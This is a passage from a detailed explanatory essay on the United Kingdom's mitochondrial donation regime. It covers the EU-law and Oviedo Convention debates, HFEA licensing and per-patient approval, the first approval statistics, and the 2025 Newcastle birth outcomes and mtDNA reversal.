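The UK was a member of the EU in 2015, so EU law gave opponents a better chance of a successful legal challenge.

Under Article 51 of the Charter, member states must comply with it "only when they are implementing Union law". Earl Howe, for the government, argued that the Regulations did not implement Union law, because fertility treatment was a matter for each state. Baroness Scotland, who had represented the UK in negotiations over the Charter, was not satisfied. She thought that Article 6(3) of the EU treaty had changed how the Charter interacted with older law. She said she had about 20 pages of concerns but did not explain them in the debate, and Howe could only repeat the advice he had received.

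Even if the Charter had applied, it would have been hard to describe mitochondrial donation as eugenic. The word usually refers to attempts to improve a population by controlling who is born, whereas this treatment helps individual couples who ask for it. The phrase "selection of persons" fits embryo testing better, and by 2015 some people born after embryo testing at British clinics were already 25. MST may also affect which child is born, but the clinic does not choose that child for their qualities.

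The clinical trials rule was the more serious problem, because it bound the UK and mentioned the germline. Ministers gave two reasons why it did not apply. One was that the directive covers trials of medicinal products, and mitochondrial donation is not one. The Department of Health said in a written answer in February 2017 that the directive was one of a set of European measures to let safe medicines move freely between countries. The other reason, which Howe gave in a written answer in February 2015, was that clinics would provide the techniques as treatment, not as a clinical trial.

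The second reason is much weaker on its own, because it might have left a formal trial of mitochondrial donation illegal while allowing doctors to offer the same procedure without a trial. Opponents in the Commons saw this problem. In an exchange that Bruce (2015) republished, one MP called approval without trials "uncontrolled experimentation", and Robert Flello, a Labour MP, replied that there could be no trials because they would breach the directive. Because the Nuffield Council's scheme included an initial research trial, its legality would have depended entirely on the argument about medicinal products.

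That argument seems sound, because nobody manufactures a product for sale or gives the patient a drug. Opponents also face a difficulty with the word "subject", which could mean the mother or the child. The procedure leaves the eggs in the mother's ovaries unchanged, and it takes place before there is a child to enrol in a trial. Schennach still found the EU rules patchy and thought it unclear whether the ban covered research on germline editing.

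### Protests and legal opinions

*Creation of Embryos with Genetic Material from More than Two Progenitor Persons* (2013), a written declaration by some members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called the treatment "a eugenic practice" and cited Article 24 of the UNESCO declaration. A second edition followed in February 2014, and both carried a notice that the text did not reflect the Assembly's position. IBTimes UK's *Politicians Condemn 'Three-Person' Human Fertilisation* reported that 34 European politicians, including British MPs and a peer, considered the treatment "incompatible with human dignity and international law".

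The Center for Genetics and Society's *New Three-Parent Baby Law 'is Flawed and Open to Challenge'* (2015) reports a written opinion from January 2015 in which Lord Brennan QC argued that the Regulations were either unnecessary or invalid under the Act, and might be open to judicial review. He also doubted that they complied with EU law. Lord Mackay answered the domestic argument convincingly. Parliament had amended the Act in 2008 specifically to allow such regulations, and courts are reluctant to conclude that a deliberate act of Parliament had no point.

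Bruce told the Commons that 44 Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had written to the Health Secretary about the clinical trials rule. The Independent reported that 50 MEPs wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, before the Lords vote, asking him to withdraw the legislation. They wrote that "modification of the genome is unethical and cannot be permitted", as quoted in AllAboutLaw's *Three parent babies the lowdown on the controversial new law*.

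Some of these MEPs had asked for a legal memo from Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal organisation. In *ADF to European Parliament*, the organisation's lawyer Robert Clarke says that Article 9 of the directive "prohibits the government from legislating anything that alters the human germ line". This overstates the rule, which covers gene therapy trials and does not limit what a parliament may legislate.

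The government had not asked the EU whether it agreed. Howe said that each state was responsible for checking its own laws and that the EU offered no advice service. He relied on his department's lawyers and on an opinion that the Wellcome Trust had commissioned from Thomas de la Mare QC, who agreed that the techniques were not medicinal products. Lord Deben thought this inadequate. According to Hansard, he complained in the debate that ministers had taken more care over European law when the subject was ticket sales.

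Lord Deben also stressed that the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, had voted against the Regulations, and said that he had done so on legal grounds. The Attorney General's explanation to his constituents, which Baroness Scotland read out, does not support this. He said that legislators should consider "what precedents are set and what lines are crossed" and that he was not persuaded the change was right at that time, but he did not say it was illegal. Baroness Scotland had given weight to a second vote, by his predecessor Dominic Grieve, but later apologised for being mistaken about it.

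Lord Mackay argued that the Regulations complied with EU law because the EU treaties gave the EU no authority over medical procedures in member states and because the European Commission had never challenged the 2008 power. The lack of a challenge is weak evidence, since no treatment could take place until a minister used the power. The argument about authority is stronger and is consistent with Howe's reading of the directive.

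Lord Hope of Craighead, a former Supreme Court judge, told the House of Lords that only a court could settle the dispute, and that no court would consider it until the Regulations existed. There is no known judgment on whether the Regulations complied with any of the five texts. The UK's departure from the EU in 2020 removed most of the practical reason to seek a judgment under EU law.

### Article 13 since 2015

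The Council of Europe has kept the ban in Article 13 but has become less clear about whether it covers mitochondrial donation. Its Parliamentary Assembly's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017) warned that deliberate germline editing "would cross a line viewed as ethically inviolable". It mentioned PNT separately, as a technique that had already led to births despite uncertainty about its long-term effects.

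A committee of the Council of Europe began to re-examine Article 13 in 2020. Its *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) left the wording unchanged but clarified that the article applies to research as well as treatment, and that a "preventive" purpose means avoiding a disease or disorder as international medical standards define it. It also clarified that nobody may use eggs, sperm or embryos for procreation after an intervention that seeks to modify the genome of descendants.

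The committee did not define "aim" or mention mitochondrial donation. Its rule on procreation applies only to interventions the ban already covers, so a defender of mitochondrial donation could still argue that the ban does not cover the treatment. But the rule makes it harder to argue that "descendants" excludes the child. If clinics may not use a modified embryo to start a pregnancy, the protection seems to begin with the person who would be born from that embryo.

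Vidalis regards the clarifications as an "authentic" interpretation by the legislator, which prevails over any other. That seems too strong, because an expert committee adopted them, thought they could "usefully complement" the convention's explanatory report, and sent them to the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's governing body, for information. A court would probably take them seriously without treating them as an amendment.

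In 2023 Schennach described the British law as permitting a "form of intentional germ line modification". He opposed it, but thought the dangers "far fewer" than those of editing nuclear DNA. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe then called for a "clear and total prohibition" on pregnancies from embryos with edited *nuclear* DNA, even if the technology became safe, in *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2023). In its own *Heritable genome editing in human beings* (2024), the Council's Committee of Ministers encouraged all members to take account of this proposal and urged those outside the Oviedo Convention to ratify it as soon as possible.

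The national bans that the Council of Europe now recommends would therefore not cover mitochondrial donation, although Article 13 is still worded more broadly. The organisation's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes stronger implementation of the convention, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts new 'Strategic Plan for Human Rights'*. Lawyers still debate the text, and Bernardo Álvarez (2026), in *Human germline genome editing*, asks whether Article 13 could be reinterpreted.

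### A country that has ratified the convention

Article 13 binds countries that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, so any of them that copied the British Regulations would have to show that mitochondrial donation does not breach the article. No British judgment would help, because British ministers never had to defend the treatment under the convention.

A country bound by the convention could argue that mitochondrial donation aims only to prevent disease in one child. If that argument succeeded, it would also weaken the ban on nuclear editing, which the government might not want. The country could instead argue that Article 13 concerns only nuclear DNA, citing the Council of Europe's recent focus on it, but a recommendation to ban nuclear editing does not establish that mitochondrial donation is lawful. If both arguments failed, the country would have to leave the convention or seek an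 amendment, which the committee declined to propose in 2022.

Article 18 would cause a separate difficulty because it prohibits creating embryos for research. The experiments on human eggs that the HFEA's expert panel called critical could involve doing this. A country that ratified the convention might have to rely on evidence from countries outside it, such as the UK, to decide whether the treatment was safe.

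The UK would face the same questions if it followed the Committee of Ministers' advice to ratify the convention. It could no longer rely on being outside the convention and would have to defend its existing law under Article 13.

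## Licensing the clinic and approving each patient

The Regulations came into force on 29 October 2015. That day, the HFEA's chair explained in a letter to clinics, *Introduction of new licensing and regulatory system for mitochondrial donation* (2015), that the regulator would take no applications until its expert panel was satisfied with the outstanding experiments. The HFEA imposed this delay, which the Regulations did not require, and mitochondrial donation remained unavailable in Britain for more than 13 months after it became lawful.

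After that, a clinic would have to ask the HFEA's Licence Committee to add MST or PNT to its licence, and then apply to the Statutory Approvals Committee separately for each patient.

### The fourth review and the decision of December 2016

The expert panel met five times in 2016 and published its fourth review on 30 November. According to the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016), researchers had made good progress on the experiments the panel had asked for in 2014. The Newcastle team had carried out PNT on normally fertilised eggs, soon after fertilisation. The embryos could develop into blastocysts, carryover was below 2%, and the team detected no increase in abnormal chromosome numbers. A team led by Shoukrat Mitalipov in Oregon had made MST more efficient, including in eggs with disease-causing mutations, and kept carryover below 1%.

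The new studies also raised a problem that the panel called reversion. Three teams had grown stem cells from embryos made by MST or PNT, to see what happened to the carried-over mtDNA as the cells multiplied. In most of the cell lines it stayed rare or disappeared. But in five of the 31 lines, or 16%, its share rose, sometimes to nearly 100% (one of eight lines in one study, one of five in another and three of 18 in the third). If the same thing happened during a pregnancy, the child could be born with the disease that the treatment was meant to prevent.

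Nobody knew how likely that was, because stem cells in a dish do not behave exactly like a fetus. *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016* (Barton, 2016) records that Andy Greenfield, the panel's chair, told the HFEA's board that more work on stem cells might not settle the question, and that learning more about reversion in human embryos would require data from patients. Steve Baker had made a similar point in the Commons as a reason to vote against the Regulations. The panel instead recommended starting with the patients who had least to lose.

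Under the Regulations, any woman whose children would be at significant risk could qualify, but the panel wanted clinics to begin only with women for whom embryo testing was unsuitable. Without mitochondrial donation, a woman whose mtDNA is all mutant would pass on only mutant copies. With donation, about five in six of her children would avoid reversion, even if it were as common in babies as in those 31 cell lines. A woman who can produce embryos with a low mutant load can already reduce the risk through embryo testing. If she chose donation instead, she would be accepting a risk that nobody could yet measure. Greenfield told the board that the restriction was an ethical decision. The panel had no scientific evidence that safety or effectiveness would be easier to demonstrate in the narrower group.

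The ten board members present on 15 December 2016 accepted the advice unanimously, and the two absent members had sent their agreement. The HFEA called the panel independent, but Greenfield was one of the ten, so the board was not an entirely separate check on the panel's work.

The board also agreed that clinics should offer prenatal testing to every patient who became pregnant, though patients could refuse it. The panel preferred amniocentesis, which samples cells from the fluid around the fetus, to a test of fetal blood, because blood comes from only one of the embryo's early cell layers. Neither test could guarantee that other tissues had the same mutant load. The panel saw no need to test the embryo before transfer, because reversion would happen after the embryo had implanted in the womb and taking cells from it might cause further damage.

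### The clinic's licence

The Licence Committee met on 9 March 2017 to consider a clinic's application to add mitochondrial donation to its licence, according to its minutes (HFEA, 2017). That month the Newcastle Fertility Centre became the first clinic to receive such a licence, according to Progress Educational Trust's *HFEA grants first UK licence to carry out mitochondrial donation*. All patients approved since then have been Newcastle's.

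The HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2016), the set of papers for the December decision, lists what a clinic must submit. It includes information for patients and donors, proof that the equipment and methods work, and plans for following up the children. The clinic must also show that each embryologist who will do the work is competent. The board agreed on three minimum standards, subject to final wording:

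- More than 70% of the embryos must survive the procedure.
- By day five, the embryos must become blastocysts at least half as often as untreated controls. If 60% of the controls do so, for example, 30% is enough.
- Carryover must average no more than 2%, and no embryo may exceed 10%.

An embryologist can show some of this skill by taking the pronuclei out of a fertilised egg and putting them back, which saves scarce donated eggs. But the embryologist cannot measure carryover that way, because all the mtDNA in the egg is the same. Measuring carryover requires moving pronuclei between the eggs of different women.

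The HFEA justified these figures mainly by showing that they were achievable. The Newcastle team had already reported 92% survival, and carryover below 2% in 79% of its PNT blastocysts. The standards were therefore based on what the most likely applicant could do, rather than on any known safe level of carryover. They still went further than the Regulations, which set no maximum. However, they apply to an embryologist's record. A patient would not normally learn the carryover in her own embryo, because the HFEA advises clinics not to take cells from it.

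Only the embryologists named on the front page of the licence may carry out any part of the process. The work must take place on the licensed clinic's own premises, not at a partner clinic. The licence conditions also require the clinic to screen egg donors for harmful mtDNA mutations and to assess any risk of mitochondrial disease in their families, although the Regulations do not. A patient cannot avoid the licensing system by having her embryos made abroad because, according to HFEA guidance, no British clinic may lawfully use them.

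Hugh Whittall, director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that the HFEA has approved a licence application* that the licence reflected the Council's 2012 recommendation to use the treatment in a research environment, with arrangements for monitoring the children. He overstated the match, because the HFEA licensed a treatment rather than the research trial the Council had wanted, and it required clinics to plan for follow-up but let families decline it.

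### How the committee decides

Specialists decide that the treatment suits the patient before the Statutory Approvals Committee sees an application. The HFEA expects the clinic's team to include a senior clinical geneticist or an expert in mitochondrial disease, and to discuss embryo testing and egg donation with the patient. The clinic then applies on her behalf. HFEA staff prepare a report for the committee, and an independent expert reviews the clinic's case.

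The committee follows a decision tree, which appears in the HFEA's *PGT-M* alongside the trees for its other work. There is one version for MST and one for PNT, with the same four steps:

| What the committee must establish | Main evidence | Origin of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic has specified MST or PNT, its licence covers that technique, and a named embryologist will do the work | Report by HFEA staff | Regulation 9 for the licence, HFEA licence conditions for the embryologist |
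| There is a particular risk of mitochondrial abnormalities caused by mtDNA | Genetic diagnosis from the clinic | Regulations 5 and 8 |
| There is a significant risk that a person with those abnormalities would have serious mitochondrial disease | Medical and family history, mutant load and scientific literature from the clinic, with the independent expert's view | Regulations 5 and 8 |
| Embryo testing would be inappropriate or unlikely to succeed | The clinic's written reasons and the independent expert's assessment of them | HFEA policy since December 2016 |

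If the committee is not satisfied at any step, it can refuse the application with reasons or adjourn it and ask for more information.

The test of particular risk requires little judgement. The HFEA's draft guidance of December 2016 treats any woman with an identified, harmful mtDNA mutation as meeting it, because the mitochondrial bottleneck makes it so hard to predict how much mutated mtDNA a child will inherit.

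The committee needs more judgement to decide whether the risk is significant and the disease serious. It considers the symptoms of the disease in its most severe form, when they usually begin, how they affect a person's life and whether treatment exists. If the worst case is not serious enough, the committee will not authorise mitochondrial donation. It then looks for evidence of the risk to this patient's children, such as an affected child, ill relatives with a similar mutant load, or IVF embryos with loads high enough to cause disease. The risk does not have to reach a minimum percentage.

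The HFEA's requirement on embryo testing can exclude a patient who meets both tests in the Regulations, as the case of the French patient whom Monnot and colleagues treated shows. Given the high mutant loads in her earlier pregnancies, a British committee could well have found a significant risk of serious disease, and she would then have met both tests. But embryo testing worked for her, so under the HFEA's policy she should not receive mitochondrial donation.

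A woman in her position might argue that the HFEA has no power to refuse her on a ground that is not in the Regulations. The HFEA could reply that the Regulations forbid treatment without its approval but do not require it to approve everyone who meets the two tests. No court is known to have decided the point. Because the restriction is policy, the HFEA can remove it without going back to Parliament, and the expert panel suggested doing so if the first patients' children showed no significant reversion.

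If an application succeeds, the committee issues a determination naming the woman and the technique. For MST, its wording makes approval conditional on the egg "subsequently being extracted" from her ovaries, but for PNT it requires only that the embryo is created after approval. So a PNT patient could apparently have eggs collected and frozen while she waits, which matters if she is in her late thirties.

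### The first 26 approvals

In December 2021 Lord Kamall, a health minister, gave Parliament a table of every approval up to then, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *IVF* (2021). The table lists the affected gene in each case, but often omits the mutation to protect the patient's identity.

| Gene | Approvals | Mutations disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| MT-ND4 | 8 | m.11778G>A in five cases |
| MT-TL1 | 6 | m.3243A>G in two cases |
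| MT-ND1 | 5 | m.3460G>A in two cases |
| MT-TK | 4 | m.8344A>G in one case |
| MT-TI | 2 | m.4300A>G in both cases |
| MT-TS1 | 1 | None |

The women waited a median of 103.5 days, or about three and a half months, between the HFEA's receipt of their application and its approval. The shortest wait was 52 days and the longest was 413. Seven women waited more than 200 days.

Four of those seven applied between September 2017 and January 2018. The committee approved nobody between late October 2017 and late May 2018, perhaps because it and the clinic were still working out what evidence an application needed. Two more applied in December 2020, during the pandemic. The 413-day wait is harder to explain by timing, because another woman with the same mutation, m.11778G>A, applied two days later and was approved in 103 days.

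The committee had granted 32 approvals by 10 May 2023 (HFEA, 2023) and 35 by 1 July 2025 (HFEA, 2025). The pace slowed from about six women a year up to October 2021 to about four a year over the next 19 months, and then to only three in more than two years. This may be because the first applicants included women who had been waiting for the law to change. In 2014, the year before the vote, Doug Turnbull said that Newcastle already had patients waiting.

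### A disease that most carriers never develop

At least seven of the first 26 approvals were for Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, since they involved m.11778G>A or m.3460G>A, two of its main causes. The number may be higher, because six more approvals involved the same two genes but an undisclosed mutation. The disease is hard for the committee to judge because most people who inherit one of these mutations keep their sight.

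Suppose a woman with normal vision has m.11778G>A in all her mtDNA, and her brother and her mother's brother both lost most of their sight in their twenties. She has an identified mutation, so the committee can readily find a particular risk.

The committee considers the worst form of the disease when deciding whether it is serious. A young adult can lose central vision in both eyes within months, usually for good, and no treatment reliably restores it. The disease rarely shortens life and is much less destructive than Leigh syndrome, but the Regulations don't require it to be fatal, so the committee has good reason to call it serious.

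The *risk* is less obviously significant. All her children will inherit the mutation. A common textbook estimate is that about half of male carriers and a tenth of female carriers lose their sight, so the average risk for a child whose sex is not yet known is about 30%. Some recent studies suggest an average of less than half that. The committee could reasonably give weight to the two affected relatives, but on any of these figures her child would probably be able to see.

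Testing her embryos for mutant load would be pointless, but testing them for sex might help. The HFEA can authorise this where a condition affects one sex significantly more than the other, and on the textbook figures, having only daughters would reduce the risk from 30% to 10%. Each daughter would still carry the mutation, though, and pass it to all her own children, so the committee could fairly conclude that sex testing was not a suitable alternative.

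The approvals suggest that the committee accepts a risk well below 50% as significant. That reading is defensible, since few people would call a one-in-three chance of blindness insignificant, but it is more generous than the HFEA's public descriptions of the treatment. In an HFEA statement on the board's decision, the chair spoke of parents at very high risk of having a child with a "life-threatening" disease. In 2025 Frances Flinter, who chaired the Statutory Approvals Committee, described the patients treated as women with "no other option to have a healthy baby who is genetically related to them". That is true of only some of the women approved. A carrier of Leber hereditary optic neuropathy has a good chance of having a healthy baby without treatment, but she has no other effective way to reduce the risk.

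### Has the committee ever refused anyone?

By 31 October 2021, the committee had approved every application it had considered, according to a government answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. No later refusal is known. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 12 March 2025* (2025) record one more approval for Newcastle.

The application numbers in the 2021 table run from M0001 to M0027, but M0023 is missing. The committee had approved every application it considered, so M0023 was not refused. The clinic may have withdrawn it, or the committee may not have decided on it yet.

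The committee's record of 26 approvals and no refusals could reflect a lack of scrutiny, but the sample is small. If the committee refused one application in ten on average, it would still approve 26 in a row about 6% of the time (0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.065). The record therefore makes a high refusal rate very unlikely but doesn't rule out a low one.

The committee has refused or adjourned applications in its other work. At two meetings in autumn 2016, it adjourned one of five applications for embryo testing and refused one of two requests for the kind of special permission clinics need to move eggs, sperm or embryos across borders in unusual circumstances. The long waits for mitochondrial donation may also reflect some scrutiny. The table does not distinguish approvals that followed an adjournment, and a request for more evidence could explain why one case took 413 days and another, with the same mutation,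 took 103.

Applications are also likely to be strong because one specialist clinic prepares them all and knows what the committee wants. The clinic directs women towards embryo testing if they are likely to have a suitable embryo, and it has little to gain from submitting a doubtful case. On balance, the clinic's careful selection explains the record better than a weak committee does. The committee probably has most of its influence before it meets, because the clinic must justify each case in writing to an outside expert.

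That influence depends on the expert's independence, which is hard to secure in such a small field. In 2016 board members worried about finding enough clinical geneticists who knew mitochondrial disease. Staff said they had already identified several, and that committees could turn to experts abroad to avoid conflicts of interest. The number of women the clinic considered but did not put forward, and its reasons, would be a better test of the system.

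### Approving conditions instead of patients

During the 2014 consultation, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the Newcastle team objected to having a central body decide each patient's case. Under the alternative, the HFEA would approve conditions and doctors would choose the patients.

Embryo testing already works this way. When a clinic wants to test for a condition that is not on the HFEA's list, the committee decides whether the condition is serious enough. Once it is listed, clinics do not need approval for each patient. In late 2016 the HFEA took about 50 days to process an application for an unlisted condition, less than the shortest wait in the table for mitochondrial donation.

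Approving each condition once, rather than each patient, would have saved some women months of waiting. The committee first approved a patient with m.11778G>A on 25 October 2018. If that decision had covered every patient with the mutation, three women who applied later would have avoided waits of 69, 69 and 70 days, and the woman who waited 413 days could have started treatment 308 days sooner. Delay matters because the number and quality of a woman's eggs decline with age. Doctors who know the patient may also be better able than a committee to judge what she needs.

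Ministers kept case-by-case approval. In July 2014 they promised to discuss "an appropriate approval process" with the HFEA, as Newcastle University (2014) reported, but the final Regulations still required a determination naming each woman. In 2021 a member of the Lords asked for the government's assessment of the small number of patients. The Department of Health and Social Care replied that it had made none, and pointed to the legal requirement to consider each case.

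The better argument for the government's position is biological. For most inherited diseases, a doctor can roughly estimate the child's risk from the mutation. With mtDNA, the risk also depends on the mutant load. Putting m.3243A>G on a list would not settle which women with that mutation should have mitochondrial donation, so someone would still have to examine each patient. Newcastle's doctors could do that, but they have a strong professional interest in the success of a programme they spent years developing, and no other British clinic has comparable experience against which to check their choices.

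The case for a list of approved conditions is much stronger when a woman has only mutant mtDNA. The main question is then how serious the disease is, and the committee need not decide that again for each patient with the same mutation. A sensible compromise would be to approve conditions for these women and keep individual review for those with both mutant and normal mtDNA, though this would need new regulations. In the meantime, the HFEA could shorten the process by reusing its earlier findings about a mutation and asking the independent expert to focus on what is specific to the patient.

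## Births and health results so far

The Newcastle clinic published its first results in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 16 July 2025, eight years after it received its licence. Seven women had given birth to eight children, four girls and four boys, including a pair of identical twins, and an eighth woman was pregnant. None of the children showed signs of mitochondrial disease. Hyslop and colleagues reported on the eggs, embryos and pregnancies, and McFarland and colleagues reported on the women's route through the clinic and the children's health.

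### From referral to birth

Since 2017 an NHS service in Newcastle has been open to all women in the UK who carry a harmful mtDNA mutation. They first visit an advice clinic, where doctors go through all their options, including egg donation, adoption and not having children. If a woman wants treatment, a second clinic examines her and her partner to work out which kind would suit her.

McFarland and colleagues counted 196 referrals. Of these, 163 women reached the advice clinic and 133 went on to the second clinic, where 51 stopped. Some had a medical reason, such as poor health (seven women) or very few remaining eggs (six), but many had other priorities or wanted to wait. Seventy women went ahead. The clinic offered embryo testing to 36 women and applied to the HFEA to use mitochondrial donation for 36. Two women were apparently in both groups. The HFEA had approved 32 of the applications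 and had four still to decide.

Hyslop and colleagues followed the 32 approved women through treatment:

| Stage | Women | Pregnancies as a share of these women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the HFEA | 32 | 25% |
| Had eggs collected | 25 | 32% |
| Had eggs injected with sperm | 22 | 36% |
| Had PNT | 19 | 42% |
| Had an embryo fit to transfer | 18 | 44% |
| Had a pregnancy confirmed by scan at seven weeks | 8 | |
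| Had given birth | 7 | |

Three of the 25 women still had all their eggs in frozen storage. Another three began treatment, but none of their eggs fertilised normally, so the embryologist had no pronuclei to transfer.

This explains why published accounts disagree about how many women had the treatment. BioNews gave 19, Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique* gave 22, and the HFEA said that 25 had "undergone pronuclear transfer", though strictly only 19 had. In the accepted manuscript of *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025) wrote that 25 women were in process or had finished. The published version changed this to 22 who had "commenced or completed" the treatment.

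The fairest way to judge success is to count all 22 women, because a woman whose eggs fail to fertilise has still been through treatment. There were eight pregnancies among them, which is the 36% rate that most reports quoted, and 32% of the women had given birth.

Each birth took many eggs. The team injected 357 eggs from patients and 572 from donors with sperm, which gave 160 pairs of normally fertilised eggs for PNT. The procedure succeeded in 127 of the 160 attempts, and 122 of the resulting embryos, or 76% of attempts, were intact the next day. That is lower than the 92% survival the team had reported from its research, but above the 70% that the HFEA requires of an embryologist. The clinic transferred a single embryo to the womb 40 times, and eight of these transfers led to a confirmed pregnancy. Carryover was also within the HFEA's limits. In 62 embryos that were unfit for transfer,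 the mother's mutation made up 1.2% of the mtDNA on average and 3.9% at most.

### Embryo testing as a comparison

Among the 39 women who had embryo testing, 16 (41%) became pregnant, and they had 18 children. In groups this small, chance could easily account for the difference between that pregnancy rate and the 36% after mitochondrial donation. Both groups had a median age of 34, and the women in each produced about the same number of eggs.

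The results do not show that the treatments work equally well. The comparison "wasn't apples-to-apples", as the blog post *Early encouraging mitochondrial donation study produced 8 babies but long road ahead* (2025) put it, because the clinic did not assign women at random. It kept PNT for those with little chance of a low-load embryo, including the three for whom embryo testing had already failed.

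The two treatments also lose embryos for different reasons. After embryo testing, the clinic set aside 42% of the good-quality embryos because their mutant load was above 30%, and in a quarter of fresh transfers it could not use the best-looking embryo. PNT patients did not lose embryos this way, but a smaller share of their eggs fertilised normally (49%, against 67% with embryo testing).

PNT did worse when Hyslop and colleagues counted transfers instead of women. Only 20% of PNT transfers led to a confirmed pregnancy, against 39% after embryo testing, although the clinic transferred two embryos at once in nine of the 51 embryo-testing procedures. More women had a positive pregnancy test and then lost the embryo before the seven-week scan after PNT than after embryo testing. Three of the six PNT patients who had such a loss later had a viable pregnancy, two of them with eggs from the same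 donor. That makes it unlikely that the women's own health, or a poor match between their nuclear DNA and the donor's mtDNA, caused the losses. The procedure itself may be responsible. No PNT patient miscarried after the seven-week scan, whereas three of the 20 pregnancies after embryo testing ended in miscarriage.

Seven women who had PNT treatment carried m.3243A>G or m.8344A>G, two of the more common causes of severe disease, and none of them became pregnant. If the eight pregnancies had been distributed at random among the 22 women, the probability that none of these seven would have become pregnant is about 2%. That calculation exaggerates the evidence because the pattern was picked out after the results were known. But Hyslop and colleagues also found that fertilisation rates varied with the mutation. If some mutations do weaken the egg itself, PNT works least well for some of the families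 who need it most, which strengthens the case for offering them MST.

### How much mutant mtDNA the children have

The team tested blood and urine at birth. The standard test cannot detect a mutant load below 3%, so for some children they used a more sensitive method as well, and its results are in brackets:

| Mother's mutation | Mutant load in her egg | Child | Load in blood | Load in urine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
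| m.4300A>G | All | Girl | 5% | 9% |
| m.4300A>G | All | Boy | Undetectable (0.06%) | Undetectable |
| m.3260A>G | 68% | Boy | 16% | 20% |
| m.3460G>A | 99% | Girl | Undetectable (0.17%) | Undetectable |
| m.11778G>A | 64% | Girl | Undetectable (0.09%) | Undetectable |
| m.11778G>A | All | Twin boys | Undetectable | Not available |
| m.11778G>A | 99.9% | Girl | 12% | 13% |

"All" means that tests on the mother's own tissues found only mutant copies. For the other women, the laboratory tested what was left of the fertilised egg after PNT.

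*Mitochondrial Donation and Preimplantation Genetic Testing for mtDNA Disease* (Hyslop, Aushev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the laboratory paper, reports the benefit as the fall in mutation load from the egg to the child's blood. The fall was 95 to 100% in six children and 77 to 88% in the other two. The boy with 16% had the smallest fall, from 68% in his mother's egg. Of the children born after embryo testing, the ten whose parents agreed to a test had loads between undetectable and 7%.

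Mutated mitochondrial DNA usually causes disease only above a threshold level. Newcastle Hospitals puts this at about 80% for the mutations in these families, and the highest level in any of the children was 20%. Some other mutations have lower thresholds, but on present knowledge none of the eight children should develop the disease their mothers carry.

The main doubt is whether levels in blood and urine reflect those in the heart, muscles and brain. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, told Scientific American that levels could be higher in other tissues and could change over time. In the mother of the boy with 16%, for example, McFarland and colleagues found the mutation in 36% of the mtDNA in blood, 79% in urine and 94% in muscle. If her son's tissues differed in the same proportions, his blood result would imply about 42% in muscle, and his urine result about 24%. Both are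 far below 80%, though 42% is more than Newcastle would normally accept in an embryo. These estimates are crude and probably too high, since differences between tissues tend to widen with age.

These measurements are much better evidence that the treatment works than the children's good health. Five of the eight have mothers with a mutation for Leber hereditary optic neuropathy. By textbook estimates, only one or two of these five would ever have lost their sight without treatment, and none would be expected to have lost it yet. In Science Media Centre Spain's *First results on babies born with pioneering technology* (2025), the Munich geneticist Holger Prokisch cited recent data putting the risk below 5% and called the choice of patients "not entirely fortunate". The two children whose mothers carry m.4300A>G are a more demanding test, because that mutation can kill in childhood. One of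 these children has an older sibling who died.

Two of the three children with a load above 3% are girls, who could pass the mutation on. The girl with 12% is in a better position than her mother, who had so little normal mtDNA that embryo testing could not have helped her. The daughter's eggs will probably vary in load, and many should have a low one, so she could use embryo testing or a prenatal test if she wants children.

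### The three children who had health problems

All eight children were healthy at birth, and five have had no medical problems since. One of the other three had a urinary tract infection, which antibiotics cured.

Another child, the girl whose mother carries m.3460G>A, began having brief startles at seven months, in which her head and neck jerked forward and her eyes blinked. Doctors diagnosed myoclonic epilepsy of infancy, a rare condition that usually occurs in otherwise healthy babies and goes away. The jerks stopped after three months without treatment, and her development has remained normal.

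The most serious case was the girl with a load of 5%. Her mother already had heart disease from m.4300A>G, and during the pregnancy the level of fat in her blood rose to about 40 times the normal maximum. The baby, who was breastfed, had prolonged jaundice, a fatty liver and high blood fats, which cleared up over three months on a low-fat diet. At about four months, a scan showed that the left side of her heart was enlarged. Cardiologists traced this to an abnormally fast rhythm, and drugs returned the heart to its normal size and function. At the time of the report, doctors were slowly reducing the drugs and considering a procedure to correct the rhythm permanently.

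The girl's heart rhythm problem needs careful explanation because her mother's mutation, m.4300A>G, affects the heart. McFarland and colleagues point out that this mutation causes progressive thickening of the heart muscle and is not known to cause rhythm problems of this kind. The girl also had a very low level of the mutation, which had become undetectable by 18 months. Her mother's high blood fats are a plausible alternative cause, since high fats in early pregnancy raise the risk of heart defects in the child. Ordinary IVF also raises this risk. One of the children born after embryo testing also had a heart defect, following a pregnancy complicated by diabetes.

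This makes it unlikely that leftover mutant mtDNA caused the problems, but does not rule out the procedure as the cause. Newcastle Hospitals argued that an effect of PNT would be expected to appear in the same way in each child. Bert Smeets, a Dutch geneticist who advises the HFEA on PNT applications, disagreed in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, noting that the procedure varies from case to case and that the donors differ. He is right, since many harmful exposures, such as smoking, injure only some of those exposed, and not always in the same organ. A fair reading is that each child's illness has a more likely explanation than PNT, and that three cases are too few to reveal any pattern.

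The team even recorded a urinary infection, which suggests that it was also monitoring the children born after mitochondrial donation unusually closely. The clinic does not routinely follow children born after embryo testing, so nobody can compare how often the two groups fall ill.

### Reversal

Carryover does not explain the loads of 12% and 16%. During each PNT procedure, the embryologist scored how much of the mother's cytoplasm came across with the pronuclei, and the scores for these two children were low. Hyslop and colleagues tested spare embryos with the same scores and found average loads of 0.7% and 1.0%, with none above 2.8%. The mother's mtDNA must have increased its share considerably after the transfer. The HFEA's expert panel had called this increase "reversion" when it saw it in stem cells, and many researchers now call it "reversal".

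The boy's figure understates the change because it covers only mutant mtDNA. Only 68% of the mtDNA in his mother's egg was mutant, so about 32 normal copies probably came across with every 68 mutant ones. If both kinds multiplied equally, his mother's mtDNA makes up about 24% of the total in his blood.

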